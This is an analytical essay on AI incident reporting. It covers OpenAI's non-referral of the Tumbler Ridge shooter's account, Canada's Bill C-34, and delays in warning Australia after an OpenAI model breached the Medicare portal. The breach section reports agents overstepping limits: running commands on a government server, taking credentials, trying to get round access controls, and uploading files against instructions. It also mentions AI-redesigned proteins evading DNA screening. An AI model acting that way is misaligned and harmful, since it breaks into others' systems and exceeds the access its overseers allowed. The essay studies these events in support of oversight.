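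Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 2025 promise may no longer stand in the same words. Both promises also concerned a model's capabilities rather than its past actions. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five companies. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but everything it described is internal. Chinese developers have less discretion, because 2023 regulations require them to report unlawful AI-generated content and users' misuse to the authorities.

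These frameworks often use vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and it was often unclear who would take the final decision. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Higher scores were achievable, since a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%. But the scoring involved judgement, and one of the assessors had also led the work behind the benchmark. The scores also reflect only what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do.

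The law may encourage this vagueness. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A careful lawyer would advise a company to write that it "may consider" notifying the government rather than promise to do so, because the weaker wording is hard to violate.

### The account that OpenAI did not refer

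On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. This is the case that Gomez and colleagues excluded under their criteria because AI had not caused the harm.

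The fullest account of what happened inside the company is a letter of 26 February from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

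A ban can reasonably require less evidence than a referral to the police, since losing a chatbot account is much less serious than a police visit. But the ban offered little protection. The shooter used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed. The company discovered that account after the attack, when her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

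OpenAI has since changed its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary explained that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation, and that the criteria now allow for this. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic checks on the automated system's thresholds.

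She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which suggests OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. If so, a second look at accounts it had already banned might have caught this one. Solomon later asked for such a review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force. Ministers had already threatened to act themselves. The Logic quoted the justice minister, Sean Fraser, as saying that if changes did not come very quickly, "the government's going to be making changes". In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

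OpenAI and its opponents agree that the company banned the account and did not refer it to the police, but much of the rest is allegation. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product, and claims that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. Victims' families, who are suing separately, allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", and that it tells banned users how to get round a suspension. Gulf News reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' suits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

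The claim about the telephone call will be hard to prove because it depends on what the police would have done with the information eight months before the attack. People outside the company and the police investigation also can't tell whether the reviewers made a defensible decision on thin evidence or overlooked strong evidence, because they haven't seen the conversations. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to show them to provincial officials.

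### How likely must an attack be?

A reviewer who looks for "credible and imminent" planning is looking for a certain kind of evidence. One can instead set the threshold by comparing the costs of two mistakes: referring someone harmless, and failing to refer someone who goes on to attack. Let p be the probability that a user is planning an attack, C_false the cost of a needless referral and C_missed the cost of a missed attack. Referring the user has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_missed. So the company should refer when

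p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If, for illustration, a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless referral, the threshold for referring a user is a 1/1,001 probability of an attack, or about 0.1%. A referral can then be worthwhile even if the user is almost certainly harmless.

Even a very accurate detector may not justify a company referring everyone it flags. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that the detector catches 99% of planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would flag 99 of the 100 planners and about 100,000 harmless people. The probability that a flagged user is a planner is therefore 99 in about 100,099, or just under 0.1%. That is slightly below the threshold, so referring every flagged user would do a little more harm than good.

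Human review changes the result. Suppose reviewers read all the flagged conversations, recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly refer 1% of the harmless users. They refer about 89 planners and 1,000 harmless people, so a referred user is a planner about 8% of the time, which is about 80 times the threshold. If the same reviewers had to wait for explicit evidence of a target, means and timing, they might recognise only 30% of the planners but wrongly refer just 0.01% of the harmless users. The table compares these policies, counting a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a needless referral.

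| Policy | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Chance that a referred user is a planner | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| Refer everyone flagged | 99 | 100,000 | just under 0.1% | 101,000 |
| Refer after ordinary review | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | about 12,000 |
| Refer after strict review | 30 | 10 | 75% | about 70,000 |

Strict review looks best to the police, because three out of four referrals are correct. But it does nearly six times as much harm as ordinary review, because it leaves 70 planners unreported. A company that takes pride in making few mistaken referrals may have set its threshold for reporting too high.

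In the example, a company using ordinary review would report about 1,000 other people along with the 89 planners, and under the assumptions given, it should still make those reports. If OpenAI did reason, as the families allege, that one report would lead to thousands, it should also have asked whether those thousands of reports were worth making.

Even ordinary review clears about ten people who are planning attacks. Each person cleared has only about a 0.01% chance of being one of them, so the reviewers are right not to refer anyone they clear, even though some will attack. Such an attack does not prove that the threshold was wrong. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account is harder to defend, because the company has said that its current criteria would have led it to refer it.

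A company with 100 million users can afford to review 100,000 flagged conversations. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 17,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. Reviewers who have to hurry will make more mistakes of both kinds, but a company that size can hire more than ten so that each has more time.

The formula assumes that a referral always stops the attack. If the police could stop only one planned attack in ten, the benefit of each correct referral would shrink and the threshold would rise to about 1%. The police may also become less effective as referrals pile up, so the right threshold for one company depends partly on how many referrals other companies send.

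The cost ratio of 1,000 is also a moral judgement. With a ratio of 100 the threshold is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.01%. A developer may not weigh needless referrals against missed attacks as the public would, because needless referrals annoy its own customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used its product. If British Columbia's lawsuit succeeds, OpenAI will have to pay some of the cost of a missed attack. Other developers will then probably refer more people, and some may refer too many.

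### The argument over a duty to report

British Columbia wants the law to take this decision away from companies. *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots* (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026) reports that Sharma argued in June that self-regulation was not keeping people safe. Premier David Eby went further in October, saying that any social media or AI company that becomes aware of a conversation between users about causing harm should have to report it to the police, just as anyone who overheard such a conversation would call 911.

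Eby was responding to new allegations about the shooting. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports on an FBI complaint alleging that a man in Washington State spent months discussing tactics, locations and weapons with the shooter on Discord, a messaging platform. The FBI obtained those chats through subpoenas and search warrants. If the allegations are true, some of the most explicit planning took place on a service unconnected to OpenAI, and a rule that applied only to AI companies would not have covered it.

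The comparison with a 911 call works badly for a company that scans millions of conversations, because a person who overhears a threat usually knows something about the speaker, the tone and the setting. Heidi Tworek, a professor of history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that people often say things like "I'm going to kill them" without meaning it. She said there is no blanket duty to report because of concerns about over-reporting and the policing of vulnerable people. In the invented example, a company required to pass on every flag would report 100,000 harmless people to the police along with 99 planners.

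Needless referrals could do considerable harm, and the harm would not fall evenly. Someone who describes violent thoughts to a chatbot may be ill or frightened, and an armed officer at the door could make things worse. If the detector wrongly flags one group more often than others, averaging the harm across all needless referrals will hide the burden on that group. Privacy also matters to safety, because people who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it, and then neither the company nor a crisis service will have a chance to help.

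A narrower duty would answer much of this criticism. The law could require a referral only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and found reasonable grounds to suspect a threat to life. OpenAI's reviewers would then have less room to insist on explicit planning before making a referral, but they wouldn't have to send the police every violent joke. Like Eby's proposal, though, this duty would depend on the company becoming aware of the conversation. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account only because it had looked. Lawmakers could also require companies to search, but that would compel surveillance of everyone's private conversations, which is where the privacy objection is strongest.

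### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government has proposed something weaker than Eby's duty. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It would have to consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression. As the bill is worded, though, the company would still decide whether to call the police.

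The proposed standard is lower than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. It requires only a suspicion of a risk, and the attack need not be imminent. Elsewhere the bill requires stronger evidence for more lasting action. A social media company that has reasonable grounds to *suspect* that an image shows child sexual abuse must block it within 24 hours, but may block it permanently only if it has reasonable grounds to *believe* so. Suspicion is a sensible standard for referral if the police respond by making inquiries, but it is harder to defend if they respond with a raid.

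The bill would be stricter about disclosure. Each company would have to give the commission a safety plan that includes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. A company could apparently comply while having no criteria, but the numbers would still be useful. If two companies' chatbots had similar numbers of users and one company had referred a hundred times as many people as the other, the commission could ask both why.

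The bill before Canada's House of Commons would also require chatbot companies to make their service interrupt a conversation as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A mistaken interruption does far less harm than a mistaken referral, so it makes sense to require an interruption on weaker evidence. The bill contains no general duty to search for harmful content, which protects privacy but means much of the scheme depends on what companies choose to look for.

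It isn't certain which services the bill would cover. To meet its definition of a chatbot service, a service must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, among other things. *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Osler, finds that ChatGPT and Claude meet the other parts of the definition and calls this part the least certain. A service must also have enough users, or the cabinet must designate it, and the cabinet hasn't set the number yet. When reporters asked whether the law should cover Discord, the public safety minister said an independent body would decide, but the bill gives the cabinet the power to designate services. Even if the bill covered Discord, it might not reach chats like those in the FBI complaint, because its duties would not apply to private messages on social media.

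Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports a warning from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association that platforms could suppress controversial but lawful speech to avoid fines. Companies would have the same incentive to be overcautious if Parliament made referral compulsory and punished only the failure to refer, because they could avoid punishment by reporting anyone about whom they had the slightest doubt. Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights that the bill engages.

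Parliament could still change the bill, which had not yet reached third reading. It passed second reading on 29 October, and the Commons heritage committee held hearings on 17 and 19 November, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech* by Rebel News, which opposes the bill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objects that the government has left dozens of important matters to later regulations. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has told reporters that he is open to "reasonable" amendments. Changing just one word, from "should notify" to "must notify", would greatly change the policy.

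### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers often apply a much more cautious standard to their models than to their users. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not established that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic still gave the model stronger protections than ASL-2 because it could not rule this out. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, wanted positive evidence of danger before they would refer a user.

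The formula can justify both approaches. An unnecessary safeguard on a model costs money and blocks some legitimate requests, while a missing one could contribute to mass deaths, so even a very small probability justifies the safeguard. A developer also has only a few new models to examine and can spend weeks testing each one. If it applied "cannot rule out" literally to its users, it would have to report nearly all of them. In the invented example, about ten of the 99,000 people whom the reviewers clear are planners, and the reviewers cannot identify them.

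The cautious standard is still useful for reviewing users because missing evidence doesn't show that a user is safe. A user who never mentions a date, for example, may have chosen one. OpenAI's revised criteria allow for that possibility without treating every user as a suspect.

Unlike a report about a person, a confidential notice to a government about a dangerous model won't send police to someone's home, though it could expose commercial secrets and take up officials' time. A needless notice therefore does fairly little harm, so the threshold for sending one should be low. A developer that strengthens a model's safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger already has enough evidence to tell the government why. Google DeepMind's 2025 promise had a higher threshold because it covered only unmitigated risks.

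## Getting a warning to the party able to act

After a developer decides to warn a government, the warning still has to reach an office that can act on it. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the best-documented case of how slowly that can happen. On 23 November 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age used them to compile a timeline, with some steps timed to the minute.

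### From the break-in to the Prime Minister's office

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the breach began when OpenAI asked an internal model, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, a public website run by Services Australia, and found that it could run commands on the server without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, and wrote a file to the server.

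Most press accounts date the break-in to 18 June, while the tabled documents give 19 June. Both are right, because it happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was late morning on 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI took 84 days to send its email, but that figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are American or both are Australian.

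OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. The agency's cybersecurity team, which checked the public inbox once a day, found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday. On Monday the team began investigating whether the flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national agency for signals intelligence and cyber defence, the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

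Nine days after the email, which would be Saturday 19 September, four more offices heard about the breach: the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. That fits Albanese's statement to reporters the following week, relayed in Lupa.cz's *AI agent OpenAI pronikl k neveřejným datům na vládním webu*, that he had heard only at the end of the previous week. He made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

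The table divides the delay into stages, using Australian dates.

| Stage | From | To | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI; Services Australia |
| Decision to notify | 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Reading | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
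| Wait before validation | 11 September | 14 September | About 3 days | Services Australia |
| Validation | 14 September | 15 September | About 1 day | Services Australia |
| Notice to ASD | 15 September | 15 September | Same day | Services Australia |
| Notice to the Prime Minister's office and the others | 15 September | About 19 September | About 4 days | Services Australia; ASD |

OpenAI first wrote to someone in Australia 83 days after the break-in, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days later. Those figures slightly understate the government's part in the delay, because Services Australia could have noticed the intruder in its own system and didn't. Counting only from 12 August, by which time OpenAI certainly knew, the company took 29 of the 38 days and the government took nine.

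### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had wanted to give Australia a full account.

Services Australia could start closing the hole as soon as it knew the hole existed, and in the meantime anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI's job was bigger, because it was trying to reconstruct everything the agent had done. It was searching billions of past runs, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A full account had some value, since a hasty notice might have named the wrong system or sent a security team looking for an intruder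 who had never been there. But such a mistake would have done Services Australia very little harm, because the agency took only about a day to confirm the flaw once it started checking.

The extra weeks may not even have made the notice accurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. After OpenAI published a fuller account in late September, Stanciuc wrote that the agent took login credentials along with internal files. If that is right, Services Australia was falsely reassured about whether it needed to change passwords when it began its investigation. If OpenAI had marked the notice as provisional, the agency would at least have known to check for itself.

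OpenAI also described the incident oddly, introducing it as a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use to report a weakness in someone else's software. OpenAI disclosed only later in the email that one of its models had already used the weakness to run instructions on a government server. When McDonald alerted his colleagues on the Monday, he too referred to "a potential vulnerability". An intrusion calls for an investigation of what the intruder took and where else it went, in addition to the repair that a vulnerability needs. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the email, although people reviewed and sent it.

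OpenAI had a better opportunity to pass on the news nine days earlier, on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister. By then the company had known about the breach for at least 20 days. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said that Altman did not mention it. It isn't clear whether Altman knew. If he did, he failed to tell a minister who could have alerted the right people that afternoon. If he didn't, OpenAI had failed to escalate the news to its chief executive, even though its security team had spent almost three weeks investigating a break-in at a foreign government's website.

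### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI announced a new system for publicly reporting misalignment, its term for models acting in ways that people did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out with six reports of such behaviour. In one, agents uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service after OpenAI had told them to use only local files.

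Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case for senior safety and alignment staff, who decide how to handle it. OpenAI will publish a case that needs no further work within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, relaying Axios. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the slower track also explains why the Medicare breach was not among the six reports. For cases on this track, OpenAI promises only "an initial notice as soon as possible".

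There is good reason to publish these cases later. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before the framework came out, and a public description might have led attackers to the portal before the agency finished its repairs. Security researchers have long practiced coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the owner privately and delays publishing so that the owner can fix it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's products, likewise does not commit to strict publication timelines.

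These reasons for delaying publication are also reasons to warn the system's owner sooner, because the flaw stays open until the owner knows about it. But the six-day and 12-day limits apply to publication, and unlike cases that embarrass only OpenAI, cases in which a model breaks into someone else's computer have no fixed deadline. OpenAI could fix this by setting a short deadline for privately warning the victim, however long the public report takes. If it had given itself even 12 business days from 12 August to warn Services Australia, its email would have gone out by 28 August, four days before Altman met Marles.

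The framework also leaves OpenAI to judge which cases are serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that the company at first saw no need to disclose what its agents had done at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But the agents had tried to get round the institute's access controls, although what they downloaded appears to have been public. This was a near miss that the institute had an obvious interest in knowing about. OpenAI told the institute on 24 September, as news of the Medicare breach was spreading.

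How OpenAI labels an event can also determine who hears about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company handled the Hugging Face attack with an ordinary security response but treated the separate "wiki incident" as a research finding about misalignment. When an agent breaks into a government portal while looking for a statistic, that is both a security incident and a misalignment finding. If OpenAI's alignment team receives the case as a finding to publish, it still needs a rule requiring it to tell the security team the same day, so that someone calls the portal's owner.

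OpenAI now says that its monitoring would catch a repeat of the Australian activity and page staff for urgent review, and that it has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. If the monitoring works as described, it would eliminate most of the 54-day delay before detection. No outsider has published a test of it, and after an alarm OpenAI would still have to promptly alert someone outside the company.

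### The government's nine days

Most of the government's delay came between receiving the email and passing it on, and much of it was avoidable. If staff check an inbox every 24 hours, no message should wait longer than that. This one waited 35.5 hours, so either Thursday's check missed it or the checks took place at irregular times. The weekend added to the delay, because the team began sorting through the notification on Friday afternoon but did not start validating it until Monday.

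Services Australia already had staff who could have done this sooner. Its Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, and analysts there ran further checks overnight on the Monday. If the inbox had alerted the centre, someone could have read the email early on 10 September and begun validating it the same day. Working at its later pace, the team would have confirmed the flaw on Friday, before the weekend.

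Gallagher admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, and pointed out that it attracts hoaxes. An experienced analyst would distrust a stranger's email saying that a famous company's AI had broken into Medicare. But the Australian government already knew OpenAI. The company's chief executive had just met the deputy prime minister, and it was helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney. A government that wants such companies to report promptly can give them a private reporting line.

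Australia's national audit office had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial's summary of the audit report.

ASD heard on 15 September, but the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear until four days later. Although the repair was already under way, Services Australia could close only its own security hole and could not see what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. The agents had also reached the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, where a model used login details embedded in a public map to retrieve system settings and logs. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September and the New South Wales bureau on 18 September. A body with a national role could have asked the company on the first day for a list of every Australian system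 involved.

Nobody at Services Australia seems to have asked OpenAI anything for some time. The company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, but the agency first contacted it for details on 22 September, eight business days later. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers flaws that other people find in OpenAI's products, sets a target of three business days for acknowledging a report. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws.)

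The messages also show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A government can reasonably want to confirm the facts before a press conference, but the same wish for a complete account had kept OpenAI quiet for 29 days. Other agencies running similar websites could have used a private warning well before either side was ready to speak in public.

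### What the rapid review recommended

In September the government commissioned a rapid review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. ASD and Services Australia helped carry it out, although their own handling of the email was at issue. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government withheld the review itself, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said that the review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders can't check that claim against the findings, and it fits poorly with the fact that staff opened the inbox once a day.

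Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendations most relevant to warnings. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore a form of safe harbour for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses. The protection would be similar to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that organisations give its cyber agencies. Recommendation 8 is to consider new criminal penalties, perhaps including an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed.

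Albanese went further than the published wording. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He also announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so for now developers decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

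A short deadline would deal with the longest delay that a reporting law can shorten, the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would do less about the delays that followed. A 72-hour rule would have brought OpenAI's report forward to Saturday 15 August. If the report had gone to the same inbox, the agency might again have waited until Monday to start checking it, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator might again have heard several days after that. The obligations that the government is considering for AI companies include "rapidly notifying the Australian government of incidents", but a company needs to know which office to notify, and at least half a dozen were involved in the Medicare case.

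Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents, and how anyone would judge their competence. OpenAI has promised a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. Its members may well have useful ideas, but a group set up by OpenAI should not make the final decision on how quickly OpenAI must report.

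### What a receiving body needs

A sender first needs to know where to send a warning, and the recipient needs to be able to trust what arrives there. Each large developer could register a few named people with the government and receive a telephone number and a secure mailbox in return. When a message came in, the officer on duty would call one of those people back to confirm it was genuine. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI similarly promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with the police. Registration and callbacks would cost almost nothing to maintain and would screen out most hoaxes.

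Someone also has to be on duty when a warning arrives. The Medicare email arrived at 2:42 a.m., when it was mid-morning in San Francisco. Most frontier developers work in that time zone, so an Australian office that keeps ordinary hours will regularly find American warnings several hours old, and a warning sent on a Friday in California will arrive on a Saturday in Canberra.

Whoever reads the message then has to check it. The duty officer can establish within minutes whether it came from OpenAI. But only the owner of the affected system can readily establish whether the flaw exists, because testing for it may mean attacking the server, which an outside body would need permission to do. The owner therefore needs standing authority to run such tests, and to take a site offline, without first getting an executive's approval.

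The Medicare warning might have reached ASD sooner if Services Australia had not tried to confirm it first. Checking first is sensible when most tips are worthless, but it delayed the warning by five days, when ASD could have started acting on it provisionally. A better rule would have a trigger that needs no technical judgement. For example, once a developer reports that its model has entered a government computer, the recipient must tell ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator within four hours, marking the report as unconfirmed if it is. If the flaw turns out not to exist, the recipient sends a correction. A few false alarms a year would be worth accepting in order to hear about a real intrusion on the first day.

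Requiring acknowledgement guards against the other failures, because a sender that gets no reply can't tell whether the recipient is working on the warning or has never opened it. The recipient should confirm receipt within a few hours, name the person handling the case and ask what else the sender knows. The sender should treat silence as a failed delivery and try someone else. Under that rule, OpenAI would have called another Australian office by the afternoon of 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a similar point to the parliamentary inquiry, saying the company should use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government hear the warning.

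### Would one contact become a bottleneck?

A single national contact for AI warnings is the obvious way to provide all this. A foreign company shouldn't have to work out which agency runs a given website, and OpenAI's four notices to Australian bodies went out over two weeks. But every warning would then depend on one office. If it were understaffed or offline, or if an officer mistook a real warning for a hoax, no one else would be warned. Its staff would also know less about a Medicare server than the people who run it.

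Genuine reports are unlikely to overwhelm such an office yet. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and only four of those it named were Australian. Ordinary reports of software flaws are a bigger worry, because AI is making flaws much easier to find. In October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. If reports like those shared a queue with developers' warnings about their own agents, the delay at Services Australia could recur on a national scale. This is another reason to give registered developers a separate line.

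The objection is strongest against an office that decides whether the affected organisation receives the warning at all. The sender can avoid that by writing to the owner and the national contact at the same time. Suppose each has a 10% chance of overlooking an urgent message for a day. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1%. In practice their mistakes won't be quite independent, because a message that confuses one office or looks like a hoax may have the same effect on the other. Two recipients are still much safer than one, and neither needs the other's permission to act.

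That arrangement leaves the national contact to look for the same problem elsewhere and make sure every affected body knows, which a single agency can't do. Two of the four Australian bodies belonged to state governments, so a federal office would need an agreement with the states about whom to call and what it may tell them. The government could also test the system by sending unannounced practice warnings in the middle of the night or on a Saturday. It would measure how long it took for someone to reply to the sender and for the news to reach ASD.

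## Who keeps information that is dangerous to publish

Even a warning that promptly reaches the right office can do harm if it explains how to carry out the attack it describes. Details of software flaws, methods of bypassing a model's safeguards and some findings in biology help attackers as well as defenders. Someone has to hold this information and decide who may see it and when the secrecy ends.

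In 2011, biologists argued over whether to publish the details of how two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The details could help people who monitor wild birds for dangerous mutations, but they could also help someone start a pandemic. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government and had no power to block publication, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the methods. The editor of *Science* replied that the journal's decision would depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. No working system existed by the end of March 2012, when the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and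 by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both journals then published in full.

### A custodian for dangerous data

Thirteen years later, a team led by Microsoft researchers found an institution to hold its sensitive data before publishing a study of DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could redesign such a protein so that the software no longer recognised it.

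The researchers used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants got through. The team then worked with the suppliers on patches and repeated the test. GlobalSpec reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. All of the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would do harm, and finding out by making them would create the hazard. The software looks for known proteins of concern, and predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has yet designed is much harder, according to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre.

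Other scientists need the sequences to check these results, and companies that sell different screening software need them to test their own products. But a list of the variants that the software missed would be very useful to an attacker. The researchers therefore deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, explained the terms in a blog post that October. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries up to the working software, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The terms allow IBBIS to release the material once it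 is no longer dangerous, and allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

This is close to what the editor of *Science* had asked for in 2011, except that a private body runs it. That may reassure applicants whose governments distrust Washington, but it leaves IBBIS with little power. If someone breaks the agreement, IBBIS can complain of a breach of contract, but it can't get a copied file back. IBBIS also has ties to the study. Tessa Alexanian, the second author, works for IBBIS, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to look after the data. Nothing suggests that either tie has affected a decision, but a researcher who wants the data in order to show that the study was wrong has to apply to a body connected with its authors. IBBIS could let refused applicants appeal to a panel that has no connection with them.

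The custodian model suits a fixed dataset that a few laboratories need. It would work badly for a warning like the one Services Australia received, because an intruder may already be inside the system while a committee is still reading the application.

### How a filter can carry a secret

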